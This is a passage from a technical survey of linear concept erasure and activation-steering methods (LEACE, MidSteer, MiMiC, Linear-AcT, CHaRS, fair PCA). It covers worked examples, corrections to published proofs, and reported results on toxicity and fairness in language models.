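In the running example, h(x) = 1 − (x₁ − x₂)/2, and the edit sends each point to (2 + x₂, x₂). It moves points by a mean squared distance of 3, compared with 2 for steering with labels and 4 for the uniform shift. The network's score x₁ − 1 − x₂ becomes 1 for every input, so the network classifies every input as class 1, compared with only 84 percent of each class under steering with labels. However, the edit flattens class 1 onto a line, whereas steering with labels leaves those points unchanged.

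### Why label-dependent edits can backfire

True labels allow a smaller edit, but that edit can write the label into the representation, as the earlier example with whole numbers showed.

Suppose a representation has a single coordinate and there are two equally common classes. In class 0, the coordinate is 0 or 1 equally often. In class 1, it is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The best guess is class 1 when the coordinate is 1 and class 0 when it is 0. This guess is right for 50 percent of inputs in class 0 and 80 percent in class 1, or 65 percent overall.

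The class means are 0.5 and 0.8, so oracle erasure adds 0.15 to class 0 and subtracts 0.15 from class 1:

| Class | Values before | Values after | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0.15, 1.15 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | −0.15, 0.85 | 0.65 |

The class means are now equal, but the classes no longer share any values, so a nonlinear classifier can always identify the class from the value. The representation's information about the class rises from about 0.07 bits to 1 bit, the maximum for two equally common classes. Even a single threshold is now more accurate. Predicting class 1 for values below 1 and class 0 for values above 1 is right 75 percent of the time.

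LEACE replaces every value in this example with 0.65, which leaves no information. EleutherAI notes that LEACE can never add information about the label, because the data processing inequality says that a function of X alone cannot reveal more about Z than X already did. EleutherAI therefore recommends ordinary LEACE over the oracle version when someone will train a deep network on the edited vectors.

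The same inequality applies to an edit that relies on a classifier's prediction, provided that the classifier sees only the representation being edited. Suppose we predict class 0 whenever the coordinate is 0 and add the mean difference of 0.3 to those inputs. The possible values are now 0.3 and 1, and the best guess of the class is still right 65 percent of the time. The class means become 0.65 and 0.86, so this edit avoids the leak but leaves 70 percent of the gap between the means. A classifier that also reads the original text or another layer may add information that the representation lacked, so an edit based on its prediction could also leak the class.

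### MidSteer

Gaintseva and colleagues developed MidSteer, an affine edit that needs no labels once fitted. They start from the fact that, for whitened data, LEACE is the same as subtracting a vector's component along the mean difference δ, provided that δ has length 1. Their published corollary omits this condition, but without it the subtraction removes ‖δ‖² times the component, which can be too little or too much.

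For steering, let Z₁ be 1 for inputs that show the source concept and Z₂ be 1 for those that show the target concept. Most inputs may show neither. MidSteer is the affine map f with the smallest mean squared change that satisfies

Cov(f(X), Z₁) = Cov(X, Z₂).

After the edit, the representation has the same covariance with the source concept Z₁ as it previously had with the target concept Z₂. If Z₂ is constant, this covariance is zero and the map is LEACE. If every input shows exactly one of the two concepts, then Z₂ = 1 − Z₁ and the constraint reverses the sign of the representation's covariance with Z₁, which swaps the concepts.

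The constraint does not always put the source mean on the target mean. Let the source concept have frequency π₁ and mean m₁, and the target concept frequency π₂ and mean m₂. The identity from the guardedness proof gives

Cov(X, Z₁) = π₁(m₁ − μ) and Cov(X, Z₂) = π₂(m₂ − μ).

MidSteer keeps the overall mean in place, so the covariance after the edit is π₁(f(m₁) − μ). Setting this equal to π₂(m₂ − μ) gives

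f(m₁) = μ + (π₂/π₁)(m₂ − μ).

The edited source mean equals the target mean only when π₁ = π₂, unless the target mean equals the overall mean μ. If 2 percent of the inputs are about horses and 1 percent are about motorcycles, the edited horse mean is halfway between the overall mean and the motorcycle mean. With the frequencies reversed, it is twice as far from the overall mean as it should be. Fitting on equal numbers of examples of the two concepts avoids the problem.

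When the frequencies are equal, the solution is

f(x) = x + h(x)(m₂ − m₁),

where

h(x) = (m₁ − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)/((m₁ − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(m₁ − μ)).

The strength is again a linear probe's score, here for the source concept against everything else. The score averages 1 over source inputs and 0 over the whole dataset, so it averages −π₁/(1 − π₁) over the remaining inputs, where π₁ is the source concept's share of the data. With two classes of equal size, this average is −1, and the target class moves back to where the source class was. If the source concept makes up 1 percent of the data, the average is about −0.01, so most other inputs need to move very little. The target mean stays exactly in place only if its score is 0, the same as the overall mean's.

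### From horses to motorcycles

Gaintseva and colleagues compared MidSteer with two edits that swap concepts, plain subtraction and LEACE-Switch. Plain subtraction removes twice the component along the mean difference, and LEACE-Switch does the same in whitened coordinates. The researchers first tried to turn horses into motorcycles in the image generator SDXL, then scored how well the images matched each word, with higher scores for closer matches.

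All three edits worked on prompts for horses, raising the match with "motorcycle" from 49.1 to between 68.7 and 69.5 and lowering the match with "horse" from 71.0 to about 52. On prompts for motorcycles, plain subtraction and LEACE-Switch produced horses, reducing the match with "motorcycle" from 70.7 to about 53, while MidSteer left it at 70.7. Plain subtraction and LEACE-Switch are designed to reverse the concept, so they are unsuitable for someone who wants only to replace horses.

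Llama 2 7B was prompted for stories, descriptions and other texts about each subject. GPT-4o-mini rated how relevant each text was to horses, motorcycles or cows, from 0 to 10. The strength β multiplies the whole displacement for MidSteer, and the subtracted component for the other two edits.

| Edit | Horse prompts: horse | Horse prompts: motorcycle | Motorcycle prompts: motorcycle | Cow prompts: cow |
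|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 0.1 | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| Plain subtraction, β = 3 | 1.4 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 9.3 |
| LEACE-Switch, β = 3 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 3.4 | 9.7 |
| MidSteer, β = 1 | 9.7 | 0.1 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
| MidSteer, β = 3 | 0.1 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
| MidSteer, β = 5 | 0.1 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 7.8 |

At β = 3, MidSteer replaced nearly all the horses and left the motorcycles and cows unchanged. But at β = 1, the only strength at which its constraint holds, it had no visible effect, so satisfying the constraint was not enough to change what this model wrote. This may be because the edits apply only to the outputs of the attention layers, while information about horses also reaches later layers by other routes.

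The theory does not cover stronger edits, which can also affect related concepts. When Gaintseva and colleagues steered from chihuahuas to muffins at β = 5, the rated relevance of texts about dogs to dogs fell from 9.7 to 3.7, and their relevance to muffins rose from 0 to 3.1. With LEACE-Switch at the same strength, the dog rating was 9.2.

### From toxicity to helpfulness

The same team also tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness, using prompts that were likely to elicit toxic text. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of the continuations, where lower is better:

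| Edit | Llama 2 7B, β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 5 | Qwen 2.5 14B, β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain subtraction | 0.385 | 0.369 | 0.380 | 0.268 | 0.253 | 0.239 |
| LEACE-Switch | 0.374 | 0.344 | 0.346 | 0.275 | 0.246 | 0.244 |
| MidSteer | 0.388 | 0.309 | 0.281 | 0.283 | 0.279 | 0.256 |

Without an edit, the toxicity scores were 0.371 for Llama and 0.265 for Qwen. MidSteer again did not help at β = 1, where toxicity was slightly higher in both models than without an edit. At β = 5, it reduced toxicity in Llama by about a quarter, clearly more than the other edits did, but Llama's helpfulness score stayed at 0.117. Plain subtraction at that strength reduced helpfulness to 0.029 and did not reduce toxicity.

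In Qwen, plain subtraction and LEACE-Switch both reached lower toxicity than MidSteer did at any strength. Plain subtraction also lowered helpfulness from 0.081 to 0.031, but LEACE-Switch kept it at 0.081. LEACE-Switch's best toxicity score, 0.244, is practically the same as MidSteer's best, 0.245 at β = 4. The scores also vary irregularly with strength, so such small differences mean little. MidSteer therefore has a clear advantage in reducing toxicity in Llama, but none in Qwen.

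## Matching covariances as well as means

Adding the mean difference to the source class changes its mean but not its covariance matrix. This is harmless in the running example, where the classes have the same covariance. When the covariances differ, a slightly more flexible classifier can still detect that difference after the shift.

Suppose the source class has mean (0,0) and covariance diag(1,4), so its coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances 1 and 4. The target class has mean (2,0) and covariance diag(4,1). Adding (2,0) to every source point makes the means equal, but the source cloud is still tall and narrow while the target cloud is short and wide. If both classes are normally distributed, a classifier that predicts "source" whenever x₂² is larger than (x₁ − 2)² is right about 70 percent of the time.

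This classifier is quadratic, since its score includes squares of the coordinates. A quadratic predictor is a linear predictor on a longer vector that lists the coordinates, their squares and their pairwise products, so the guardedness theorem also covers it. The class means of the longer vector are equal exactly when the classes have the same mean and covariance on the original vector. When they do, no quadratic predictor beats the best constant predictor on any convex loss.

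### The second steering problem

Singh and colleagues therefore add a constraint on the covariance. With class 0 as the source and class 1 as the target, the task is to choose W and b to

minimise E‖WX + b − X‖² over class 0, subject to Wμ_0 + b = μ_1 and WΣ_0Wᵀ = Σ_1.

Their solution, which they call MiMiC (minimally modified counterfactuals), is

W = Σ_0^(−1/2) (Σ_0^(1/2) Σ_1 Σ_0^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_0^(−1/2), b = μ_1 − Wμ_0.

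The exponent 1/2 stands for the positive definite square root of a matrix. Both covariance matrices must be invertible. In one dimension, W is the target's standard deviation divided by the source's. If the two covariances are equal, W is the identity and the edit is a translation.

The formula is correct, but the published proof does not establish it. According to the proof, the constraints alone determine W and the objective is irrelevant. In fact every matrix

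W = Σ_1^(1/2) Q Σ_0^(−1/2)

satisfies the covariance constraint if Q is orthogonal, meaning a rotation or reflection. Such a W first rescales the source to a round cloud, then turns the cloud, which leaves it round, and finally stretches it to the shape of the target. In the example with unequal spreads, all of the following maps give the source the target's mean and covariance, with b = (2,0) in each case. The cost is the mean squared displacement of the source class.

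| W | Effect on the source | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| diag(2, ½) | Doubles the first coordinate and halves the second | 6 |
| [[0,1],[1,0]] | Swaps the coordinates | 14 |
| diag(−2, −½) | Doubles and halves, then reverses both signs | 22 |

The formula gives the first map. It costs 6, compared with 4 for the translation alone, so matching the covariance adds 2.

The proof also wrongly treats the problem as convex. If the covariances are equal, W = I and W = −I both satisfy the constraint, but their average, the zero matrix, does not. A stationary point of the Lagrangian is therefore not necessarily a minimum. The published Lagrangian equations imply that W is symmetric, but all three matrices in the table are symmetric. The proof is missing the condition that W must be positive definite, so that xᵀWx is positive for every nonzero x.

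### Deriving the map

For a symmetric W, the constraint is WΣ_0W = Σ_1. Multiplying both sides by Σ_0^(1/2) from the left and from the right gives

(Σ_0^(1/2) W Σ_0^(1/2))² = Σ_0^(1/2) Σ_1 Σ_0^(1/2).

If W is positive definite, so is the matrix inside the square on the left. A positive definite matrix has only one positive definite square root, so taking that root of both sides and cancelling the outer factors gives the formula for W. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) correctly state in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* that the solution is unique among positive definite matrices.

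It remains to show that this solution is the cheapest. Let Y be any new representation of a source input X, with mean μ_1 and covariance Σ_1 over the class. Write x = X − μ_0 and y = Y − μ_1 for the deviations from the means. The cost is

E‖Y − X‖² = ‖δ‖² + tr Σ_0 + tr Σ_1 − 2E[xᵀy],

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on which edit we choose, so we want E[xᵀy] to be as large as possible. For the positive definite W above,

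0 ≤ ‖W^(1/2)x − W^(−1/2)y‖² = xᵀWx + yᵀW⁻¹y − 2xᵀy.

The averages of xᵀWx and yᵀW⁻¹y are tr(WΣ_0) and tr(W⁻¹Σ_1). The constraint gives W⁻¹Σ_1 = Σ_0W, so these averages are equal. E[xᵀy] is therefore at most tr(WΣ_0), with equality only if y = Wx for essentially every input.

The argument does not require the edit to be affine, so MiMiC is the smallest edit among all maps that match the mean and covariance, including nonlinear and random ones. Similarly, the translation is the smallest edit among all maps that match the mean.

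### Transport between normal distributions

Substituting the solution into the cost gives

‖δ‖² + tr Σ_0 + tr Σ_1 − 2 tr((Σ_0^(1/2) Σ_1 Σ_0^(1/2))^(1/2)).

An edit that turns the source distribution into the target distribution must also match its mean and covariance, so its transport cost is at least the minimum needed to match those two alone. This lower limit on the cost of optimal transport is called Gelbrich's bound. MiMiC reaches it if both classes are normally distributed, because an affine map of a normal distribution is also normal, and a normal distribution is determined by its mean and covariance. Singh and colleagues point out that their formula is the one Knott and Smith published in 1984 for transport between normal distributions.

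If the classes are not normally distributed, they may still differ after the edit. *Measuring Optimal Transport in Transformer Depth* (2026) gives a sense of how large the remaining difference can be, although it compares successive layers of a network instead of two classes. At the exit of the language model Pythia-160m, the mean-and-covariance map explained 39 percent of the change from one layer's cloud of vectors to the next. The remaining 61 percent agreed closely with the optimal transport between the clouds, so it was not just noise.

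### Bias by neighbours

In 2019 Gonen and Goldberg observed that word embeddings can still cluster by gender after an edit that is supposed to remove it. Singh and colleagues turn this into a number. Let X_0 and X_0′ be two independent draws from class 0 and X_1 a draw from class 1. The *expected bias by neighbours* is

|E‖X_0 − X_0′‖² − E‖X_0 − X_1‖²|,

the difference between the average squared distance within class 0 and the average squared distance from class 0 to class 1. The distance within the class is 2 tr Σ_0. The distance between the classes is ‖δ‖² + tr Σ_0 + tr Σ_1. The bias is therefore

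|‖δ‖² + tr Σ_1 − tr Σ_0|.

After MiMiC, the classes have equal means and covariances, so the bias is zero whatever the shape of their distributions. But the formula shows that equal means and equal total variance are enough. In the example with unequal spreads, both classes have a total variance of 5, so translation alone reduces the bias from 4 to 0, even though a quadratic classifier can still identify the class 70 percent of the time.

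Local clusters can also remain when the bias is zero. Suppose a representation has one coordinate. In class 0 it is −1 or 1 with equal probability. In class 1 it is 0 with probability 1/2, and −√2 or √2 with probability 1/4 each. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, so MiMiC changes nothing and the expected bias is zero. Yet the classes share no values, so in a large sample the nearest neighbours of every input belong to its own class. *SAKE* (2025), which uses the same map to edit facts in language models, states that matching means and covariances eliminates bias by neighbours. This is true of the average distance, but an input's nearest neighbours can still all come from its own class.

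Singh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and measured the neighbourhoods directly. For 1,000 biographies from the Bios dataset, they counted how many of each one's nearest neighbours, by cosine similarity, had the same gender. After MiMiC, about 52 percent of the 128 nearest neighbours did. They call this the random baseline because 52 percent of the biographies are of men, but random neighbours would match about 50 percent of the time (0.52² + 0.48²). The result is still close to chance, and mean matching reduced the clustering less than MiMiC did.

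### Occupation classifiers on Bios

For their main fairness test, Singh and colleagues moved the representations of men's biographies onto those of women's biographies, using a classifier to choose which vectors to edit. They then trained a new logistic regression to predict occupation. They compared their two edits with LEACE and with a method by Xian and colleagues that post-processes a classifier's predictions. The latter method did not converge for Llama 2. Each cell gives the root-mean-square gap in true positive rates, followed by accuracy in percent.

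| Edit | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 / 79.9 | 0.168 / 67.6 | 0.143 / 78.6 |
| LEACE | 0.137 / 79.7 | 0.093 / 67.0 | 0.133 / 79.5 |
| Post-processing | 0.146 / 74.2 | 0.112 / 62.7 | – |
| Mean matching | 0.141 / 79.7 | 0.094 / 67.0 | 0.139 / 79.7 |
| Mean-and-covariance matching | 0.093 / 78.5 | 0.070 / 66.0 | 0.085 / 78.3 |

Mean matching and LEACE give nearly the same results in all three models. Matching the covariance as well gives the smallest gap in each model. It reduces the original gap by about 40 percent in BERT and Llama 2 and by 58 percent in GPT-2, and lowers accuracy by 0.3 to 1.6 points.

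Covariances matter even to a linear classifier because they affect its true positive rate. This rate is the share of a class's examples for which the correct class scores highest, so it depends on the spread of the scores as well as their average. The improvement is an empirical finding, and the theory does not guarantee it, because MiMiC matches the genders' means and covariances over the whole dataset and not within each occupation.

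### Dialect and sentiment

The advantage disappeared in a second experiment. Singh and colleagues used tweets labelled as African-American English or Standard American English, and trained a classifier on Llama 2's representations to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative. Half of the tweets were in each dialect and half had each sentiment, but the researchers varied the correlation between the two labels by changing the share of African-American English tweets that were positive from 50 to 95 percent. The edits moved the representations of Standard American English tweets onto those of African-American English tweets.

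| Positive share of African-American English tweets | Gap: no edit | Gap: mean | Gap: mean and covariance | Accuracy: no edit | Accuracy: mean | Accuracy: mean and covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.064 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 84.5 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| 65% | 0.096 | 0.014 | 0.028 | 86.6 | 81.2 | 80.4 |
| 80% | 0.134 | 0.021 | 0.041 | 88.1 | 73.6 | 73.4 |
| 95% | 0.193 | 0.069 | 0.086 | 90.7 | 64.7 | 64.7 |

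Without an edit, the gap between dialects grows as the labels become more closely linked. Both edits remove most of this growth, and mean matching gives the smaller gap in seven of the ten settings that Singh and colleagues tested. Their claim that the dependence disappears completely is a little too strong, because the gap still rises at 95 percent.

They also describe the effect on accuracy as moderate, but accuracy falls by 26 points in the most skewed setting. (The table uses the full results in the paper's appendix, which differ from the accuracies in its main text.) Much of this loss is unavoidable. When 95 percent of the tweets in one dialect are positive and 95 percent in the other are negative, dialect alone predicts sentiment with 95 percent accuracy. Making the dialects' means equal removes this shortcut, along with most of the average difference between positive and negative tweets.

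### Toxicity in GPT-2

Singh and colleagues fitted both edits to sentences with human toxicity labels. They applied the edits to GPT-2 large at every step of text generation, but only to vectors nearer the toxic mean, and tested them on 10,000 non-toxic prompts. The table also includes figures they took from earlier work for two methods that require further training. DAPT trains the model further on non-toxic text, and DExperts combines the model's predictions with those of additional models.

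| Method | Worst-case toxicity | Toxic share | Perplexity of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.66 |
| Mean matching | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.00 |
| Mean-and-covariance matching | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 |
| DAPT | 0.27 | 0.09 | 30.27 |
| DExperts | 0.21 | 0.02 | 27.15 |

Matching the covariance cuts worst-case toxicity by about a quarter, to roughly the level of DAPT, without any training. But it makes the text less fluent and slightly more repetitive, with the ratio of distinct words to tokens falling from 0.58 to 0.54. DExperts is better on both toxicity and fluency. Singh and colleagues suspect that fitting the edits only to last tokens made them less effective.

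Applying the covariance-matching edit to every vector reduced worst-case toxicity to 0.17, the lowest of any method compared, but it also damaged ordinary text, as mentioned earlier. The example with unequal spreads shows how an edit meant for one class can damage the other. The map W = diag(2, ½), b = (2,0) moves the target mean from (2,0) to (6,0) and changes the target covariance from diag(4,1) to diag(16, ¼). It also doubles the distance between the class means, from 2 to 4. Translating both classes by the same vector would preserve both that distance and the target covariance.

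### One scale and one shift per coordinate

MiMiC needs a full covariance matrix for each class. For BERT, W has 768² = 589,824 entries, and with fewer examples than coordinates Σ_0 has no inverse. *From Suppression to Repair* (2026), which uses the same map to stop vision-language models from describing objects that are not in an image, deals with this in two ways. It fits the map only within a small subspace of k dimensions, and it replaces each estimated covariance Σ with

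(1 − ρ)Σ + ρ(tr Σ/k)I + εI,

where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and ε is a small positive number. This pulls the estimate towards a round cloud and makes it invertible, but the map then matches the adjusted covariances instead of the measured ones.

Linear-AcT, which Rodríguez and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids large matrices by treating each coordinate separately. For each coordinate, it sorts the source and target values, pairs them in order, and fits a straight line through the pairs by least squares. The line maps the source mean to the target mean. It also matches the standard deviations if the two sets of values have the same shape; otherwise, the transformed source values are somewhat less spread out than the target values. When used to suppress a concept, Linear-AcT leaves values outside the range of the source examples unchanged, because the fit is unreliable there. *Conditional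 Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026), which transports activations along random paths on a sphere, likewise leaves an activation unchanged if few examples are near it.

Transforming each coordinate separately cannot fix differences in correlation. Suppose both coordinates have variance 1 in both classes, but their correlation is 0.5 in the source and −0.5 in the target. If the coordinates are normally distributed, Linear-AcT reduces to a translation, so the sum of the coordinates still has variance 3 in the source and 1 in the target. MiMiC would make these variances equal.

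Rodríguez and colleagues fit these maps layer by layer, in the same order as concept scrubbing. In a follow-up, *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) train the maps for all layers together. Their method, LinEAS, sums the squared differences between the sorted source and target values over every coordinate and layer, and reduces the total by gradient descent. Training can thus adjust an early layer's map for its effects on later layers, but the class means no longer match exactly by construction.

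Each method was fitted to 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. The table gives the percentage of continuations that a classifier flagged as toxic. The model in the last row was fine-tuned by reinforcement learning with the same classifier as its reward, which gives it a considerable advantage.

| Method | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | DeepSeek 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.00 | 4.00 | 4.30 | 3.92 |
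| Mean difference, middle layer | 2.86 | 4.93 | 4.72 | 4.00 |
| Mean difference, every layer | 1.15 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 1.20 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.50 | 1.60 | 2.23 | 2.25 |
| LinEAS | 1.07 | 0.73 | 2.30 | 1.88 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.07 | 0.83 | 1.97 | 1.30 |

The low figures for the mean-difference edit at every layer are misleading, because the edit badly damaged the models. Gemma's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 53.0 to 26.9 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Linear-AcT and LinEAS lowered accuracy by less than one point in every model. LinEAS took 564 seconds to train, compared with 16 for Linear-AcT and 5,940 for reinforcement learning.

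This comparison does not show how much the rescaling contributes, because the methods also differ in where they edit the network. The mean-difference vectors were added to the residual stream, the running sum that carries each addition forward to all later layers, while the other two methods edited different points.

Training the layers together made it easier to combine edits. The team fitted separate maps for concepts such as "night" and "elephant", then applied two in succession. Both concepts appeared in 1.3 percent of the generated sentences with Linear-AcT, 19 percent with a version of LinEAS that penalises unnecessary changes, and 17 percent when the prompt asked for both.

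On tasks other than toxicity, the extra scale factor does not always help. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* compares Linear-AcT with adding the mean difference at a single layer, using scores from 0 to 100 and tuning the strength of each method:

| Model | Emotion: mean difference | Emotion: Linear-AcT | Personality: mean difference | Personality: Linear-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
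| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6 | 50.0 | 75.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 61.9 | 50.9 | 77.2 | 81.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.9 | 51.6 | 77.2 | 76.7 |

Linear-AcT does better on personality traits in two models and much worse on emotions in all three.

### Transport between clusters

Abdullaev and colleagues argue that a single normal distribution is a poor model of a concept such as toxicity, which takes several forms. Their method, CHaRS, divides each class into clusters and computes a transport plan between them. The plan specifies what share of each source cluster goes to each target cluster and favours pairs that are close together. CHaRS then moves an activation by a mixture of the displacements between clusters, weighted towards the clusters nearest to it.

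In theory, each pair of clusters should have its own map that matches both mean and covariance. Abdullaev and colleagues decided against such maps because estimates of so many large covariance matrices would be noisy and slow to use. They assume instead that the two clusters in each pair have equal covariances, so each map is a translation.

They report less toxicity with CHaRS than with Linear-AcT in three models. The share of toxic continuations fell from 0.67 to 0.53 percent in Gemma 2 2B, from 1.93 to 1.23 percent in Llama 3 8B, and from 1.80 to 1.03 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B. They conclude that CHaRS does not reduce general ability relative to Linear-AcT, but perplexity on Wikipedia was slightly higher and accuracy on MMLU slightly lower in all three models.

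Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, asked how much of this differs from adding the mean difference. Let p_i and m_i be the share and centre of source cluster i, q_j and n_j those of target cluster j, and π_ij the share of the source class that the plan sends from i to j. The shares leaving cluster i add up to p_i, and those arriving at cluster j add up to q_j. The average displacement is therefore

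Σ_ij π_ij(n_j − m_i) = Σ_j q_jn_j − Σ_i p_im_i = μ_1 − μ_0.

Under any transport plan, the displacements average to the difference between the class means. The one-to-one pairing of clusters in *IDEEA* generally lacks this property because it doesn't split a cluster across several targets, as a transport plan can.

CHaRS can thus differ from ordinary steering only if an activation's weights differ from the cluster sizes. With the settings in the released code, the two are nearly equal, and the average push was within 3 percent of the mean difference. Makarov ran CHaRS and the plain mean difference at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Granite 3.1 2B. He found them statistically equivalent in all eight tests, to within 10 percent for toxicity and 2 percent for perplexity. He did not see the advantage over Linear-AcT that Abdullaev and colleagues report for Gemma, and he did not test the two larger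 models.

He then built a version that treats tokens differently, with 32 clusters fitted to individual tokens and most of the weight on the nearest ones. At strength 1, toxicity did not differ significantly from toxicity under mean-difference steering. At strength 3, which pushes activations about three times as far as matching the means requires, the new version left 37 to 39 percent less toxicity than the mean difference in Gemma and 51 to 61 percent less in Granite. Its perplexity in Granite was 17 percent higher at equal strength, but lower when Makarov increased the strength of the mean difference until toxicity was the same. The gain in Granite also appeared with two other toxicity classifiers, but the gain in Gemma appeared with only one of them.

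Treating tokens differently may explain little of even this gain. Makarov also tested a nearly constant vector built from the same clusters. This vector's direction differed somewhat from that of the mean difference, and at strength 3 it left about 30 percent less toxicity than the mean difference did in both models.

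## Fair PCA: projections that equalise group means and covariances

MiMiC can match any two invertible covariance matrices because it edits one class and leaves the other alone. *Fair PCA* has less freedom because it applies the same projection to everyone. The projection compresses the data and doesn't require a group label for the person whose data it processes. It can easily make the group means equal, but sometimes it cannot make the covariances equal.

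### Ordinary PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses vectors with d coordinates into k numbers while losing as little as possible. It chooses k perpendicular directions of length 1, the columns of a matrix U, and replaces x with Uᵀx. Multiplying by U again gives UUᵀx, an approximate reconstruction of x. If the data have mean zero, the U with the smallest mean squared reconstruction error is also the one that keeps the most variance,

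tr(UᵀΣU),

because the variance kept and the error add up to the total variance, tr Σ. The best directions are the k eigenvectors of Σ with the largest eigenvalues.

We can extend the running example with a third coordinate that has variance 2, the same mean in both classes and no correlation with the other two. The total variance is then 3 + 1 + 2 = 6. With k = 1, PCA projects onto the direction (0.92, 0.38, 0) and keeps a variance of 3.41, or 57 percent of the total. This direction is close to the mean difference, so the projected value still helps predict the class. If the classes are normally distributed, a threshold on that value classifies about 72 percent of points correctly.

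### The ideal constraint and its relaxation

In *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*, Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023) look for the projection that keeps the most variance while hiding a group label z, such as gender. Ideally, h(Uᵀx) would be independent of z for every function h of the projected data Uᵀx.

Sometimes no projection achieves this. In an example by Kleindessner and colleagues, every member of group 0 is at the centre of a circle and the members of group 1 are evenly spaced around it. Projecting onto any line through the centre sends all of group 0 to zero, but at most two members of group 1. Checking whether the projected value is zero therefore identifies the group almost perfectly.

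They relax the constraint in two ways. They consider only linear functions wᵀUᵀx + b, and they require these to be uncorrelated with z instead of independent of it. The example shows that neither relaxation is enough by itself. What remains is the condition

Uᵀδ = 0,

which means that the projected groups have the same mean. This is the null-space condition for erasure, with Uᵀ in place of P. It always has solutions if k is less than d, but it may hide very little. In the circle example, the group means coincide from the start, so the relaxed constraint allows every projection.

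### Null space first, eigenvectors second

The algorithm has two steps. It first finds d − 1 perpendicular directions of length 1 that are all perpendicular to δ, and makes them the columns of a matrix R. Every permitted projection then has the form U = RΛ, where the columns of Λ are also perpendicular and of length 1. The variance kept is

tr(ΛᵀRᵀΣRΛ),

so the remaining problem is ordinary PCA with RᵀΣR in place of Σ. The second step takes the k eigenvectors of RᵀΣR with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of Λ, and returns RΛ.

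In the three-coordinate example, the columns of R are (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), and RᵀΣR is diag(1,2). With k = 1, fair PCA keeps the third coordinate, whose variance of 2 is 33 percent of the total. With k = 2, it also keeps the second coordinate and so deletes only the direction of δ, as mean projection does.

The algorithm takes on the order of nd² + d³ operations for n data points, the same as ordinary PCA. With m groups, the projection must remove up to m − 1 directions, so a solution is guaranteed for any k up to d − m + 1. To hide several attributes at once, such as gender and race, Kleindessner and colleagues combine the constraints for each.

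The relaxation loses nothing if both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix. Any projection that equalises their means then makes their distributions identical, so no function of the projected data can reveal the group.

To trade fairness for accuracy, Kleindessner and colleagues also propose appending the ordinary PCA representation, multiplied by a small number λ, to the fair one. A classifier that penalises large weights makes little use of the appended part. But that part still contains everything ordinary PCA keeps, so a classifier trained without such a penalty can recover the group information by using larger weights.

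### When no projection can equalise the covariances

A stricter version of the problem adds the constraint

Uᵀ(Σ_0 − Σ_1)U = 0,

where Σ_0 and Σ_1 are the covariance matrices of the two groups. This may be impossible to satisfy. Suppose that group 0 varies more than group 1 in every direction, for example because Σ_0 = 4I and Σ_1 = I. Any direction that we keep then has a variance of 4 in one group and 1 in the other.

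An oblique map like LEACE would not help. If we apply the same matrix A to both groups, their covariances differ by A(Σ_0 − Σ_1)Aᵀ. The diagonal entry for a row a of A is aᵀ(Σ_0 − Σ_1)a, which is positive unless a is zero. A shared affine map therefore equalises the covariances only if it sends every input to the same point. MiMiC handles this case by halving each deviation from the mean in group 0 and leaving group 1 unchanged.

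The two constraints can also conflict when neither group varies more in every direction. In the earlier example with unequal spreads, the covariance matrices are diag(1,4) and diag(4,1). Both groups have variance 2.5 along the diagonal (1,1), so projecting onto it would equalise the covariances. But the mean difference is (2,0), so only projecting onto the second coordinate equalises the means. The variances there are 4 and 1, so no projection onto a line satisfies both constraints.

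In general, an exact solution exists only if k is small enough. The largest possible k is the number of zero eigenvalues of Rᵀ(Σ_0 − Σ_1)R plus the number of positive eigenvalues or the number of negative ones, whichever is smaller. The smaller count is used because each direction in which one group varies more must be combined with a direction in which the other group varies more.

Group-specific edits avoid these conflicts, but they can change one group's data much more than the other's. *FairProp* (2026), which studies fair representations of network nodes, derives the one-dimensional case of oracle erasure and notes that equalising the means can move the two groups by different distances. A group that makes up 10 percent of the data moves nine times as far as the other group.

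### The parameter l

Kleindessner and colleagues therefore equalise the covariances only approximately. After removing δ, they compute the eigenvectors of Rᵀ(Σ_0 − Σ_1)R and keep the l with eigenvalues closest to zero, the directions along which the groups' variances differ least. They then apply ordinary PCA within the space spanned by those directions. The parameter l can range from k to d − 1. At l = d − 1 the method is fair PCA, and smaller values bring the covariances closer together but usually keep less variance.

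The paper illustrates this with two normally distributed groups in 10 dimensions whose covariances differ greatly. After fair PCA reduces the data to two dimensions, the groups still have clearly different shapes. With l = 5, the groups overlap.

This method can miss an exact solution. If the groups in the example with unequal spreads had the same mean, projecting onto (1,1) would satisfy both constraints. But the eigenvectors of Σ_0 − Σ_1 are the coordinate axes, with eigenvalues −3 and 3, so with l = 1 the method keeps one axis, along which the variances differ by 3. Because it evaluates each eigenvector separately, it misses combinations in which the differences cancel.

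*Fair Streaming Principal Component Analysis* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar relaxation, which deletes the mean difference and the m directions in which the groups' second moments, E[xxᵀ], differ most. This is always possible if enough dimensions remain, because the covariances no longer have to be equal. If one group varies more in every direction, it still does so in the directions that are left.

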